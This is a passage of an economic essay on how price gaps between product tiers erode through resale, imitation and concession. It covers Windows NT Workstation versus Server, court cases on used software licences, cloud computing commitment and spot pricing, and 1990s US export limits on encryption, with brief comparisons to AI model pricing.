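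Microsoft defended the price gap by describing Workstation and Server as very different products. A representative told editors at *InfoWorld* magazine that no change of settings could make Workstation's kernel, the core of the operating system, behave like Server's.

That September, *Differences Between NT Server and Workstation Are Minimal* (Schulman, 1996) showed that this was wrong, relying mostly on research by the programmer Mark Russinovich. Every program file in Workstation was byte-for-byte identical to the same file in Server. When the computer started, the kernel read two entries in the registry, the system's database of settings, to determine whether to run as Workstation or Server. The previous version, NT 3.51, had only one such entry, and users could change it with Microsoft's own editing tool. Version 4.0 monitored both entries, changed them back if anyone altered them, and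 displayed a warning about a licence violation. Russinovich wrote a program that bypassed this protection. *PC Week* tested an altered copy of Workstation as a web server and found that it performed as well as Server.

In shops, Workstation cost $260, and Server cost $730 with five client licences or $1,080 with ten. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer told *PC Week* that the company earned about $1 billion from servers. He said Workstation cost 35% as much as Server, so revenue could fall to $350 million if customers switched. His 35% matches the five-licence price. At the ten-licence price, Workstation cost 24% as much as Server, and revenue would have fallen to about $240 million.

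Microsoft then changed its explanation. Jonathan Roberts, a marketing manager, acknowledged that the two editions shared a program file and said this made them easier to build and test. He said the registry setting triggered 48 changes in the kernel, which led to 700 more in other software. Schulman replied that these were ordinary configuration values, such as memory limits, that users had traditionally adjusted themselves.

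Schulman's evidence was strong for companies that only wanted to run a website. For them, the licence was almost all that separated the editions, so Workstation was a damaged good. The evidence was weaker for companies running an office network, for which Workstation was simply a smaller product. Ruley (1996) pointed out in *How to Tell NT-W from NT-S* that Server came with about 100 extra files, including tools for managing network addresses and users, and supported four processors to Workstation's two. A computer could also be set up as a domain controller, which manages a network's logins, only when Server was first installed.

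### Whether the price gap survived

In September 1996, after the disclosure, Microsoft extended the ten-user limit to nearly all programs on Workstation, including shared calendars and internal mail, according to *Microsoft Expands Workstation Limits* (Ruley, 1996). Microsoft vice president Jim Allchin said the rules "will not change". The company had already offered a cheaper way to comply. For 90 days, customers who had "inadvertently" used an older Workstation as a server could upgrade to Server for $409 (Microsoft, 1996).

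Software companies also offered ways around the limit. Artisoft planned a product that would let hundreds of people share one Workstation's hard drive. An Artisoft executive said the company was staying out of the debate (Panettieri, 1997, *Vendors Help Users Break NT License*).

The price gap between the desktop and server editions persisted. Microsoft (1996) listed Windows NT Workstation 4.0 at about $319 and Server 4.0 with ten client licences at about $1,129, a difference of $810. For Windows 2000, Tech Monitor reported the same $319 for the desktop edition, and the server edition with ten licences cost $1,199, a difference of $880.

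Most companies probably had little to gain by changing the registry. A firm with 20 servers would have saved about $16,000 at retail prices, but it would also have lost Microsoft's support, risked an audit, and run its network on a modification that Microsoft might disable in the next update. A hobbyist with one computer risked little, but probably wouldn't have paid $1,080 anyway.

Microsoft eventually gave way on websites. From Windows 2000 on, anonymous visitors no longer needed client licences, according to Microsoft (1999). BetaNews' *Windows Server 2003 Pricing Unveiled* (2003) reported that a new Web edition of Windows Server would sell for $399, while the Standard edition started at $999. Directions on Microsoft (2003), an analyst firm, found that other prices per licence hadn't changed, apart from one cheaper licence for outside users. By then many websites ran on Linux, which is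 free, so competition probably did more than the registry dispute to bring the price down. The lower price applied only to web servers, so an office that needed a server for its staff paid the same as before.

### Does the buyer own the copy?

Legal resale of spare copies harms a software seller's prices more than licence violations do. Customers who break a licence may have to pay damages, but a buyer of a legally resold copy gets the full product without breaking any rule. The legality of resale depends on whether the original customer bought the copy or only received permission to use it.

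In 2012, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a dispute between Oracle and UsedSoft, a German reseller, that Oracle couldn't stop its customers from reselling their software licences. The customers had paid a fee, downloaded a program and could use it for an unlimited time, under a licence that barred them from transferring it. The court's *An author of software cannot oppose the resale of his ‘used’ licences* (2012) explains that this arrangement was a sale, whatever Oracle called it. The new owner could download the program, with its updates, from Oracle's website. *Usedsoft Gmbh v Oracle International Corp*, a case summary, quotes the court's reasoning that sellers could otherwise avoid the rule on resale just by calling a sale a "license".

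The court attached two conditions that protect software vendors. Anyone who resells a program must make their own copy unusable, and a customer whose licence covers more users than they need may not split it and sell the surplus. Oracle licensed its program in blocks of 25 users, so a firm with 15 users couldn't sell its ten unused places.

American law, by contrast, let Autodesk block the resale of its old software. An architecture firm had ten copies of AutoCAD Release 14 and upgraded to a newer version for $495 a copy, when a new licence cost $3,750. Autodesk required customers who upgraded at this price to destroy the old version. The firm instead sold its old copies to Timothy Vernor, who resold two of them on eBay for about $600 each. If such resale were legal, Autodesk would receive $495 for an upgrade that left two working copies in use, and the second user might otherwise have paid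 $3,750. Autodesk had once made customers return a disc before they could upgrade, but stopped because the process was slow and unworkable.

The Ninth Circuit ruled that Vernor couldn't resell the copies because the architecture firm had never owned them. It held that a customer is a licensee, not an owner, if the seller calls the agreement a licence, significantly restricts transfers and imposes notable restrictions on use. A seller can meet all three conditions by writing them into its contract. Autodesk told the court that bans on resale let it charge students and schools less. eBay, supporting Vernor, argued that resale lets people buy below the retail price. The court called the arguments on both sides serious but left any change in the law to Congress.

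Both are right about part of the effect. If resale is legal, a business can end up with a cheap academic copy, and the seller may respond by raising the academic price. If resale is illegal, a small firm that would have bought a used copy for $600 has to pay $3,750 or go without.

### ValueLicensing against Microsoft

ValueLicensing, a British company that resells Windows and Office licences other businesses no longer need, has brought a £270 million claim against Microsoft (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft pursues Supreme Court appeal in £270 million software resale case*). *JJH Enterprises v Microsoft*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that ValueLicensing accuses Microsoft of stifling resale between 2014 and 2022 by moving customers from permanent licences to subscriptions and by putting restrictions in their contracts. ValueLicensing also alleges that Microsoft gave discounts to customers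 who surrendered or kept their old licences instead of selling them.

ValueLicensing sued Microsoft under competition law, but the case soon came to depend on copyright, because ValueLicensing would have lost nothing if nobody could legally resell Office licences. In 2025, Microsoft argued that Office is more than a computer program because it includes icons, help files and clip art, and that the European resale rule doesn't cover those, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft turns to the UK Supreme Court after losing twice*.

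The Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected this argument in November 2025. It also ruled that companies may split up their volume licences and resell part of them, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Microsoft Corporation and ors v JJH Enterprises Limited*. This is consistent with the UsedSoft ruling because Oracle's customers shared one copy on a server, while each Windows or Office user normally has a separate copy. The Court of Appeal dismissed Microsoft's appeal on July 7, 2026, according to SCL's *Court of Appeal dismisses appeal relating to “used” software licences* (2026).

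Two weeks later, the Competition Appeal Tribunal paused most of the case while Microsoft sought permission to appeal to the UK Supreme Court. Its *Reasoned Order (Extended Stay)* (2026) allowed only ValueLicensing's requests about disclosure and confidentiality to go ahead. Guyot's *Licences d'occasion* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeal refused permission in October. The Supreme Court can also grant permission itself, so Microsoft may still get its appeal. The courts have decided only the copyright questions, not whether Microsoft broke competition law.

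### How subscriptions ended resale

Resellers have repeatedly won in court in Europe, but the rule allowing resale covers only licences without a time limit. Suppose a company with 1,000 permanent Office licences, bought at $300 each, cuts 200 jobs. It could sell the 200 spare licences for $100 each, and another business would get Office at a third of the price. If the company had subscriptions instead, it could cancel 200 accounts at the next renewal but would have nothing to sell, so the other business would have to subscribe too.

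The reseller's stock also shrinks over time, since customers who move to subscriptions stop buying the permanent licences that would have reached the used market years later. *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a post on the lawyer's blog Internet Cases, said on the day of the AutoCAD ruling that rights in physical copies were already becoming less important as software moved to the cloud.

Accounts also partly replace audits. The seller can count its own subscribers, although it can't easily tell when two people share a login.

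### Discounts, sign-on and features that move down

Software companies also narrow the price gap between editions themselves, mostly through private discounts. Microsoft told customers in 1999 that most of them would pay less than the list price for Windows 2000 because they would buy it preinstalled on new computers or through its volume programs. For many companies that bought both editions, the gap was therefore smaller than the $880 difference in list prices.

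Single sign-on lets employees use one company login for many programs. Many companies that sell subscription software include it only in their most expensive edition, a surcharge that critics call the "SSO tax". The surcharge is an effective way to find customers who will pay more, because a firm with 2,000 employees needs to cut off a departing employee's access everywhere at once, while a firm of five can do this by hand. But a small firm that wants the extra security has to buy the whole expensive edition, though features do move into cheaper products when rivals include them.

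In 1999, Microsoft advertised that Windows 2000 Server included single sign-on while Novell charged extra for it. But Microsoft slightly raised the price of Server at the same time, citing its new security and directory features as a reason. Microsoft's concession did little to end the surcharge across the industry, where it is still common more than 25 years later.

Sellers can also withdraw concessions. In August 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that from November 1 each of its online services would have the same price at every volume level. The change applied to each customer at its next renewal, or earlier if it bought a new online service. It did not affect prices for software that customers run on their own machines, or the price lists for the US government and for education. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that customers with 15,000 or more users had been getting the 12% discount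 automatically.

Losing a 12% discount raises the price by 13.6%, because the customer pays $100 instead of $88. An organization with 20,000 users and a list price of $50 per user per month would pay $12 million a year instead of $10.56 million. Large customers can still try to negotiate for the discount they used to get automatically.

Microsoft said it wanted simpler licensing and clearer prices. The ITAM Review suggested that it might also want to move customers to a contract based on how much they use. Neither explains why Microsoft kept the discounts on software that customers install themselves. One reason may be that those customers can keep using an old version or, in Europe, buy used licences, while customers of an online service lose it when they stop paying. Microsoft hasn't said this, but the customers who lost the discount did have fewer alternatives.

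### Resale, imitation and concession compared with AI

Of the three routes of erosion, resale was the strongest while customers held permanent copies, and it has weakened as they moved to accounts.

| Route | Evidence from business software | Erosion of the price gap |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Legal in the European Union and upheld in Britain, but mostly blocked in the western United States; subscriptions leave nothing to resell | Strong for permanent copies, weak for subscriptions |
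| Imitation | Rivals' web servers and free Linux competed with Windows Server for websites | Moderate, mainly for one use |
| Concession | Cheaper Web edition, private discounts, single sign-on included in Windows; Microsoft later withdrew volume discounts | Partial and sometimes reversed |

Customers of a closed AI model have even less control over it than software subscribers, because they never receive the model and so have no registry to edit. The nearest equivalent to Russinovich's program is a prompt that gets past a filter, like the ones Amazon's researchers found for Fable 5. Anthropic could block that technique for all its customers at once by changing the filter on its servers, whereas Microsoft could do little about copies of Workstation it had already sold. Open-weight models are closer to the old software, because users hold their own copies.

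Serving a model also costs money. When the sheriff's department installed a program on 2,344 extra computers, the seller lost possible sales but spent nothing on those users. When people share a Claude subscription through a relay, Anthropic pays for the computing each of them uses. Concessions also cost more. Once Microsoft had developed single sign-on, it could include it in every copy of Server for almost nothing, but if Anthropic included Fable in a $20 plan, it would have to pay for more computing for every subscriber who used it. Part of the price gap between a large model and a small one also reflects the higher cost of serving the large one, whereas the gap between Workstation and Server never reflected a difference in cost.

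Software lasts much longer than an AI model. The architecture firm got its AutoCAD copies in 1999, and Vernor could still sell them for about $600 each in 2007, after Autodesk had stopped selling that version. A frontier model's share of revenue falls within months, and its developer can switch it off. A used market in last year's models therefore poses little threat to an AI company, though the company has to keep releasing better models to charge its top price.

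## What do cloud computing tiers show?

Software companies curbed resale by moving customers from copies to accounts, while cloud computing companies never handed over copies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the servers in their data centers, and businesses pay by the hour or the second to run their own programs on them. Cloud computing resembles AI more closely than boxed software does, because the provider keeps the product on its own premises and meters its use, and each extra customer uses machine time and electricity.

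### One machine at several prices

Providers sell the same machine in several ways. A customer who rents on demand can start it at any time and pays only while it runs. A customer can also commit to paying for one or three years, whether or not the machine is busy, in return for a lower rate. Spot machines are ones that would otherwise stand idle. They are usually cheap, but the provider can take them back in the middle of a job.

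Google Cloud's *Memory-optimized pricing* gives the prices of m3-megamem-64, a large machine with 64 virtual processors and about a terabyte of memory.

| Way to buy | Price per hour | Cost of a full year | Use above which it beats on-demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $7.20 | $63,114 | – |
| One-year commitment | $4.26 | $37,341 | 59% of hours |
| Three-year commitment | $2.16 | $18,940 | 30% of hours |

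The customer owes the committed price for every hour, so a commitment breaks even when the share of hours used equals that price divided by the on-demand price. For a one-year commitment, that share is 59%, or about 14 hours a day. A firm that runs the machine for ten hours every weekday uses 2,600 hours a year and pays $18,732 on demand, half the cost of the one-year commitment.

With the three-year discount, all three years cost $56,819, less than one year of continuous use on demand. Spot machines are sometimes cheaper still. Google takes 60% to 91% off the on-demand price for most types, which would put this machine between $0.65 and $2.88 an hour.

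Providers also set quotas on how much an account can use, and customers who need more have to ask. The copy of Amazon's customer agreement kept by ConductAtlas forbids using the service in a way intended to avoid fees or exceed quotas. For government work, Amazon runs a vetted tier called GovCloud, a set of separate American regions where it screens customers who open accounts. Separate regions cost more to run, but agencies that must use them also have few alternatives, so it is unclear how much of any price premium covers cost. The same is true of OpenAI's 10% surcharge for FedRAMP service.

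### What the discounts pay for

The price of a cloud machine rises nearly in proportion to its hardware. *Competition on Price and Quality in Cloud Computing* (Kilcioglu and Rao, 2016) reproduces a Microsoft price list in which the price started at $0.077 an hour for one processor core and doubled with each doubling of the hardware, up to $0.616 for eight cores.

Spot discounts also reflect a real saving, since the provider has already paid for the idle machine and renting it out adds little cost beyond electricity. Some of the conditions on spot machines sort buyers as well. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, doesn't allow spot machines to run Microsoft SQL Server or IBM software packages. Licensing may be the reason, but the rule keeps many companies with commercial databases from using the cheapest machines.

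Commitments are harder to judge. At the prices above, Google would earn as much from renting the machine on demand as from a three-year commitment if on-demand customers used it only 30% of the time. It is not clear that on-demand machines sit idle the other 70%.

The best public evidence is *Usage Patterns and the Economics of the Public Cloud* (Kilcioglu, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which uses four months of logs from a major provider. On an average day, the gap between the busiest and quietest hours in a region was only 2.6% of its highest recorded use. Most customers' use was also steady, and the few with large swings rarely had them at the same time. A provider facing such steady demand shouldn't need to keep most of its machines spare. But the paper gives use as a share of the peak, to protect the provider's confidential information, so it doesn't show how many machines were unused even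 at the peak.

A commitment also protects the provider from being left with old hardware. Kilcioglu and Rao say that providers replace their machines about every three years, so a three-year commitment covers most of a server's working life. The rest of the discount probably comes from charging buyers according to their alternatives. A firm that will need a machine constantly for three years could buy its own, so the provider has to offer it a good price. A firm with a sudden need can't wait for a server to arrive and will pay the on-demand rate.

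Kilcioglu and Rao also worked out when a provider would make its cheap machines worse on purpose. Customers pay by the hour, so a slower machine brings in more money for the same job. If a provider cuts a machine's speed by a quarter, a job that took one hour at $1 takes 80 minutes and costs $1.33. The slowdown also pushes impatient customers toward more expensive machines. In their model, a provider without rivals slows its cheap machines as customers' willingness to pay rises, and competition prevents this. AI companies that bill by the token lack the first motive, because a slow answer contains as many tokens as a fast one.

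### Whether selling idle machines pays

Renting out spare machines at a discount brings in new customers but also tempts existing ones to switch to the lower price. Suppose a provider has 100 machines and rents 60 of them on demand at $7 an hour, earning $420. It offers the idle ones at $2, and 30 new jobs arrive. If five on-demand customers also switch, the provider earns $385 plus $70, or $455. If 15 switch, it earns $315 plus $90, or $405, which is less than it earned with the machines idle. It breaks even if 12 switch.

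Abhishek, Kash and Key (2012), in *Fixed and Market Pricing for Cloud Services*, expected switching between services to matter more. They modeled a cloud as a set of queues. Users differ in how much they value a job and how much they mind waiting, and each chooses either a fixed-price service or an interruptible market. In their theory and simulations, offering only the fixed price typically earned the provider more than offering both, though not always.

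Cloud providers must keep many machines idle for maintenance and for customers with long-term contracts. *Cloud Pricing* (Dierks and Seuken, 2022) uses queueing theory and game theory to model selling this idle capacity in a spot market, accounting for the customers who switch to it and the cost of interrupting jobs. The paper derives a condition under which adding a spot market raises the provider's profit and leaves no user worse off. Whether a given cloud meets the condition depends on its own costs, which providers keep private.

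The versioning condition from the earlier sections also applies to cloud computing. *Pricing and bidding strategies for delay differentiated cloud services* found that selling different speeds pays only if the correlation between a job's value and its sensitivity to delay exceeds a threshold. If the most valuable jobs can wait, a cheap slow tier mostly gives discounts to customers who would have paid full price.

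Kilcioglu and colleagues found that Amazon's spot market was very small compared with its standard offers and generally traded at a fixed minimum price. Steady demand explains why more elaborate pricing wasn't worthwhile. The waste from a fixed price grows with the square of the size of the swings in demand, so swings of 20% would cause about 60 times as much waste as swings of 2.6%.

Utilization of the rented machines varied by about 20% to 30% over a week, more than demand for them did, because customers left them switched on overnight. If customers learned to switch them off, demand would vary too. Even then, two posted prices, peak and off-peak, would capture most of the gain from an auction.

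### Reselling commitments

Resale of cloud computing developed for committed machines, which are the same product as on-demand machines at a lower price. Nobody can resell a spot machine as a guaranteed one, because it is a different product.

Amazon allows some resale of cloud commitments. Customers can sell the remaining term of a Reserved Instance, one of its two main kinds of commitment, on Amazon's own marketplace if more than a month is left. This makes committing less risky, which probably helps Amazon sell commitments. But AWS's service terms, updated in May 2026, prevent customers from using the marketplace to get around Amazon's prices. The terms bar customers from buying Reserved Instances in order to resell them there, and require Amazon's approval to resell any bought through a discount program. Customers can't transfer Savings Plans, the other main kind of commitment, or Capacity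 Blocks, the reservations Amazon sells for machine learning.

Intermediaries also found a way to share one commitment among several customers. Suppose a machine costs $1 an hour on demand, or 60 cents an hour with a commitment to pay for all 24 hours of the day. One customer needs it for 12 hours by day and another for 12 hours by night. Each pays $12 a day on demand, and neither would commit, since that costs $14.40. A reseller can buy one commitment for $14.40, use it for both customers and charge each of them $9. The customers save $3 each, the reseller keeps $3.60, and Amazon gets $14.40 instead of $24.

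AWSInsider's *Firms Seize on AWS Policy Change Disrupting Cloud FinOps* (2025) describes resellers buying commitments under one account and spreading the discounts over many clients on a large scale. In November 2024, Amazon announced that it would end this practice. It told partners in a letter that commitments were "only for a single end customer's AWS usage", effective June 1, 2025. Microsoft and Google already had similar restrictions.

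Resellers can still buy commitments for a client, but an executive at one vendor told CIO Dive that the commitments must be in the client's name and appear on the client's bill. Ben Schaechter, whose company Vantage sells a compliant alternative, said the change ended the pooling business overnight, apart from any exceptions that resellers negotiate. He expected it to surprise many small companies that didn't know their savings came from a pool.

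Amazon said in its letter that the discounts were for long-term, steady use. The pool in the example has perfectly steady use, but Amazon gains little from this because it already serves day and night customers on the same machines, where their swings in use cancel out. Pooling let irregular customers pay the same price as steady ones, and the ban restored the price difference. This suggests that part of the commitment discount was there to sort steady buyers from irregular ones.

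Large customers can still pool within their own organization, so a conglomerate with 50 divisions can smooth out its use in a way that 50 independent startups cannot. In November 2025, AWS gave large customers finer control over which of their accounts share a discount (*Savings Plans and Reserved Instances Group Sharing is now generally available*, 2025).

### The same model at several speeds

AI companies have copied much of this design. The table shows what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra in September, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. The model is the same in every row.

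| Service | Input / output, per million tokens | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (called Priority until July 30) | $20 / $100 | Quicker answers at a steadier speed |
| Standard | $10 / $50 | Ordinary speed |
| Flex | $5 / $25 | Slower answers, and sometimes none when machines are short |
| Batch | $5 / $25 | Results within a day |

OpenAI's Standard tier corresponds to on-demand cloud machines, and its Flex and Batch tiers correspond to spot machines. The discount is smaller than for most spot machines, perhaps because a batch customer gives up less. The job may be delayed, but the customer doesn't lose a machine partway through and have to start again.

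Fast service has limits too. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a 99.9% uptime commitment for GPT-6.2 Astra but no guaranteed speed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it lists a guaranteed speed of more than 80 tokens a second. Fast requests count toward the same quota as the other services, and if a customer's use rises too quickly, OpenAI may send the extra requests to Standard service.

Speed costs more to supply because a fast server handles fewer requests at once. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, add that the cost rises steeply as speed nears the hardware's limit. They calibrated their model to clusters of two generations of Nvidia chips, with the newer chips as the premium tier. In the model, selling two tiers earned 26% to 66% more profit than the best single tier when hardware costs were a large share of a request's value.

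When requests were worth far more than they cost to serve, every type of customer chose the faster chips, so one tier was enough. Speed tiers should therefore matter more as AI moves into low-value, high-volume work. The economic model has a single seller. Sankaralingam also works at Nvidia, which sells the premium hardware.

Zhong (2026), in *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services*, reaches a different design for customers who differ only in urgency. The seller should give everyone the same, best service and limit how long each customer can use it. A reporter on deadline gains nothing from answers that arrive tomorrow, so she buys a small allowance at a high price per unit. An analyst in no hurry buys a large allowance at a lower rate. Each customer chooses the plan meant for them, so the seller doesn't need to weaken the model. This fits usage caps on a shared model, but Zhong leaves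 out customers whose tasks differ in value, which is the usual reason for also selling a smaller model.

Speed tiers are hard to resell for the same reason that spot machines are. A reseller who buys Batch at half price can't sell it as Standard, because the answers arrive too late. The AI counterpart of the pooled commitment is a subscription that relay services split among many users.

### Why the cloud's tiers have held up

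Amazon has sold Reserved Instances and spot machines since 2009, according to Holori's *AWS Policy Update* and Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances* respectively. In 2017 it replaced spot auctions with prices it sets itself, and in 2019 it added Savings Plans, but customers still choose among on-demand, committed and interruptible machines.

Metering and account control partly explain why cloud tiers have lasted. Amazon calculates every bill, so it could end pooling by changing how it applies discounts. Account control doesn't work by itself, though, since resellers had pooled commitments for years before Amazon acted. Cloud tiers also reflect real differences in cost and reliability far more than Workstation and Server did, so they would probably have lasted longer than those two did even with weaker enforcement.

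Imitation has lowered cloud prices without removing the tiers. Kilcioglu and Rao ran the same programs on two providers' machines every day for a week. One provider was cheaper at every size, and the other was faster. Their model predicts that such price differences can persist. When one major provider cut its prices in summer 2015, the other two didn't follow.

Amazon has lowered cloud prices mainly by introducing new machines. Kilcioglu and Rao found that it tended to launch each generation at a lower price while keeping the old one expensive, so that some older machines cost more than better new ones. AI prices have also fallen mostly through new models.

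| Route | Evidence from cloud computing | Erosion of the price gap |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Intermediaries pooled commitments until Amazon banned it in 2025; Amazon's marketplace allows limited resale | Moderate for commitments until 2025, weak since; negligible for spot |
| Imitation | Rivals offer the same kinds of tier, but their prices differ | Weak between tiers, though it lowers prices overall |
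| Concession | Cheaper new generations, while old machines keep their prices | Weak between tiers |

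## What does export-grade cryptography show?

Software companies and cloud providers chose their own tiers, but in the 1990s the US government imposed one on American software companies, most of which didn't want it. They could sell encryption of any strength at home, but abroad they could freely sell only a weakened version, called export-grade.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, and an attacker with no better method can try every key until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key, the usual limit for exports, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

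In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Goldberg (1997), then a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, reported testing 100 billion keys an hour on about 250 idle computers there. At that speed, trying every key would take 11 hours for 40-bit keys, 82 years for 56-bit keys, and roughly 28 trillion times the age of the universe for 128-bit keys.

### A weak version that earned its sellers nothing

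US law treated encryption as a munition, so most exports needed a licence from the State Department. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a two-year study for Congress, dates the 40-bit limit on keys to a 1992 agreement between the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Mass-market programs that kept to the limit needed only one review. The Council's committee found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

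The government also capped the length of a second kind of key. Before two computers can exchange encrypted messages, they have to agree on a key. Browsers do this with public-key cryptography, which needs much longer keys than the encryption of the messages does for the same security. Exportable programs could use public keys of at most 512 bits, and this limit caused trouble again in 2015.

IBM slowed down a printer so it could charge some customers less than others, but sellers of weak encryption got no such benefit. The Council found that corporate customers saw strong encryption as the standard and the export version as substandard, so sellers lost business with the weak version and had little chance to charge extra for the strong one.

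Marketing and supporting a second version also cost money, and about half of US vendors' sales were abroad. If the second version costs $3 million a year and strong encryption would add $2 million of profit at home, the company earns more by selling the weak version to everyone.

Many Americans therefore got weak encryption too. Netscape limited the downloadable version of its browser to 40-bit keys because foreigners could get it, while the boxed version for the United States and Canada could use 128 bits. Downloading was easier, and far more Americans had the weak version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the Council expected that many would not. The FBI told the committee that export controls might have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States, where the law set no limit.

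### From eight days to 22 hours

In July 1995, Hal Finney posted a recording of an encrypted order to Netscape's online shop and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, read it in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Another team had finished about two hours earlier.

Netscape (1996) replied that Doligez had read only one message, and that 40-bit keys still protected credit card numbers because breaking a key cost more than a card number was worth. It also asked customers to help it lobby against the export controls. Its argument about cost soon weakened. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer. A year later, Goldberg broke one in 3.5 hours on idle machines.

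Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, collected the times for the main public challenges.

| Key length | Challenge issued | Time to break | Computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | July 1995 | 8 days | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers |
| 40 bits | August 1995 | 32 hours | Machines of about 200 volunteers |
| 40 bits | January 1997 | 3.5 hours | About 250 |
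| 48 bits | January 1997 | 13 days | Up to 5,000 at once |
| 56 bits | January 1997 | About 90 days | Up to 14,000 in a day |
| 56 bits | January 1998 | 39 days | Volunteers' machines |
| 56 bits | July 1998 | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine |
| 56 bits | January 1999 | 22 hours | The same machine and volunteers |

The last two breaks were partly luck, because the right key turned up in the first quarter of the search. The purpose-built machine, owned by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, would have needed more than nine days to try every 56-bit key. Even so, the export limit stayed at 40 bits for more than four years while the time needed to break such a key fell from days to hours. Tech Monitor reported that the Council had advised lifting export controls on 56-bit encryption and raising the limit from time to time as technology improved.

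### Other ways to get strong encryption

Customers abroad could also get strong encryption without an American seller. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free program for encrypting email, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and someone else posted it on the internet. By 1993, he was under criminal investigation for possibly breaking the export laws. PGP was available all over the world by the time the Justice Department closed the case without charges in January 1996.

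Australian programmers wrote two free tools that got around the encryption limit in Netscape's export software. SSLeay gave anyone the code for strong web encryption, and Fortify changed the export version of Netscape's browser so that it could use 128-bit keys. A British company, MarketNet, was already running a 128-bit web server in 1995.

Critics of the controls often cited a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The Council's committee read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found many of them badly designed. One British product accepted keys of a single character and recommended at least six. A key of six letters and digits, ignoring capitals, has about 2.2 billion possible values, roughly 1/500 as many as a 40-bit key. The committee did not think American products were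 better on average.

### Banks, Lotus Notes and the government's share of the key

From early on, the government let companies export encryption products of any strength if they were only for banking or money transactions. According to the Council, security officials accepted that the world's financial system deserved strong protection, and banks were the main customers for encryption at the time. American firms' foreign subsidiaries could usually get licences too, but only case by case. One technology company was still waiting after more than a year for a licence that officials had described as a formality. When a US bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

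Netscape and Microsoft later built the bank exception into their export browsers, which contained 128-bit encryption but used it only when a website presented a special certificate. At first, only financial institutions could get these certificates. Customers abroad already had the strong encryption on their computers, much as buyers of Windows NT Workstation had the code for Server.

IBM's Lotus division made a different deal for Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared documents. Its American customers had 64-bit keys, and its foreign customers had lost confidence in 40-bit ones. In January 1996, Lotus began selling a 64-bit version abroad that included 24 bits of the key in each encrypted message, in a form only the US government could read. At Goldberg's speed, the government would have needed at most 11 hours to find the rest of a key, while anyone else would have needed up to 21,000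 years to find the whole key. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, quotes the program's developer, Ray Ozzie, calling the deal "a short-term, pragmatic solution" and not the right one for the long term.

In December 1996, the government offered other companies a similar trade. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing or selling products with key recovery, which lets officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. Companies had to renew the permission every six months by meeting agreed milestones. In *Modifications to Encryption Proposal*, a memo to the vice president, CIA director Deutch (1996) had described the six-month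 licence as part of a tougher approach to products without key recovery. The government therefore intended the relaxation to give it more access to messages in return for slightly longer keys.

### How the limit ended

The government dropped most of these conditions within three years. In September 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) let companies export encryption of any key length to banks in listed countries without key recovery. A December 31 rule in the Federal Register (1998) extended this to insurers, medical users and online merchants, and stopped requiring key-recovery plans for 56-bit products. By then, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

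These exceptions needed careful definitions. Online merchants could use strong encryption for orders and payments but not for general messaging. The medical exception left out foreign drug manufacturers and military hospitals. A seller had to know what each customer did and what the product was for, as Anthropic does when it checks applicants for Mythos.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) replaced these exceptions on January 14, 2000. Companies could export encryption with keys of any length to non-government customers, and could also export retail products to foreign governments. These permissions did not cover seven countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea. The Bureau still reviewed products first, but a company could usually start selling to non-government customers 30 days after it applied.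 Programmers could post free source code online if they told the Bureau where it was.

Competition from Europe helped bring about the next relaxation of US export controls. American companies worried that the European Union would let its own firms sell encryption freely among its members, and the Bureau promised to respond if it did. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) recounts that the EU ended its controls on these sales in 2000 and that the United States then ended its own for exports to EU members and several other Western countries.

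### What the controls cost

The Council collected estimates from three trade groups, all of which wanted the controls relaxed, and added a minimum of its own.

| Estimate by | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993, from an outside survey |
| National Research Council | At least a few hundred million dollars a year | The market that the controls affected |
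| Business Software Alliance | $6 billion to $9 billion | Revenue at risk in 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3 billion to $6 billion a year | Sales of encryption products at risk in 2000 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30 billion to $60 billion | Sales of related computer systems at risk |

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) could not determine the size of the market affected by export controls to within a factor of 100. Much of the disagreement was over what counts as a lost sale. If a foreign bank buys a $2 million computer system from a European firm because the American one has weak encryption, and the encryption itself is worth $20,000, the loss to American firms could be counted as either $20,000 or $2 million. The larger figure is sometimes fairer. People bought Lotus Notes to work together, for example, but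 the Council thought it would not have been viable without encryption. The Council also warned that ending the controls would not guarantee American products a market abroad.

These estimates leave out what customers lost. One multinational's support office in China belonged to a Chinese firm, so the exception for American-controlled companies didn't easily cover it. Intruders apparently copied its files, which encryption would have helped protect. Small software companies without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products altogether, which made those products less safe for Americans too.

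### Delay as the aim

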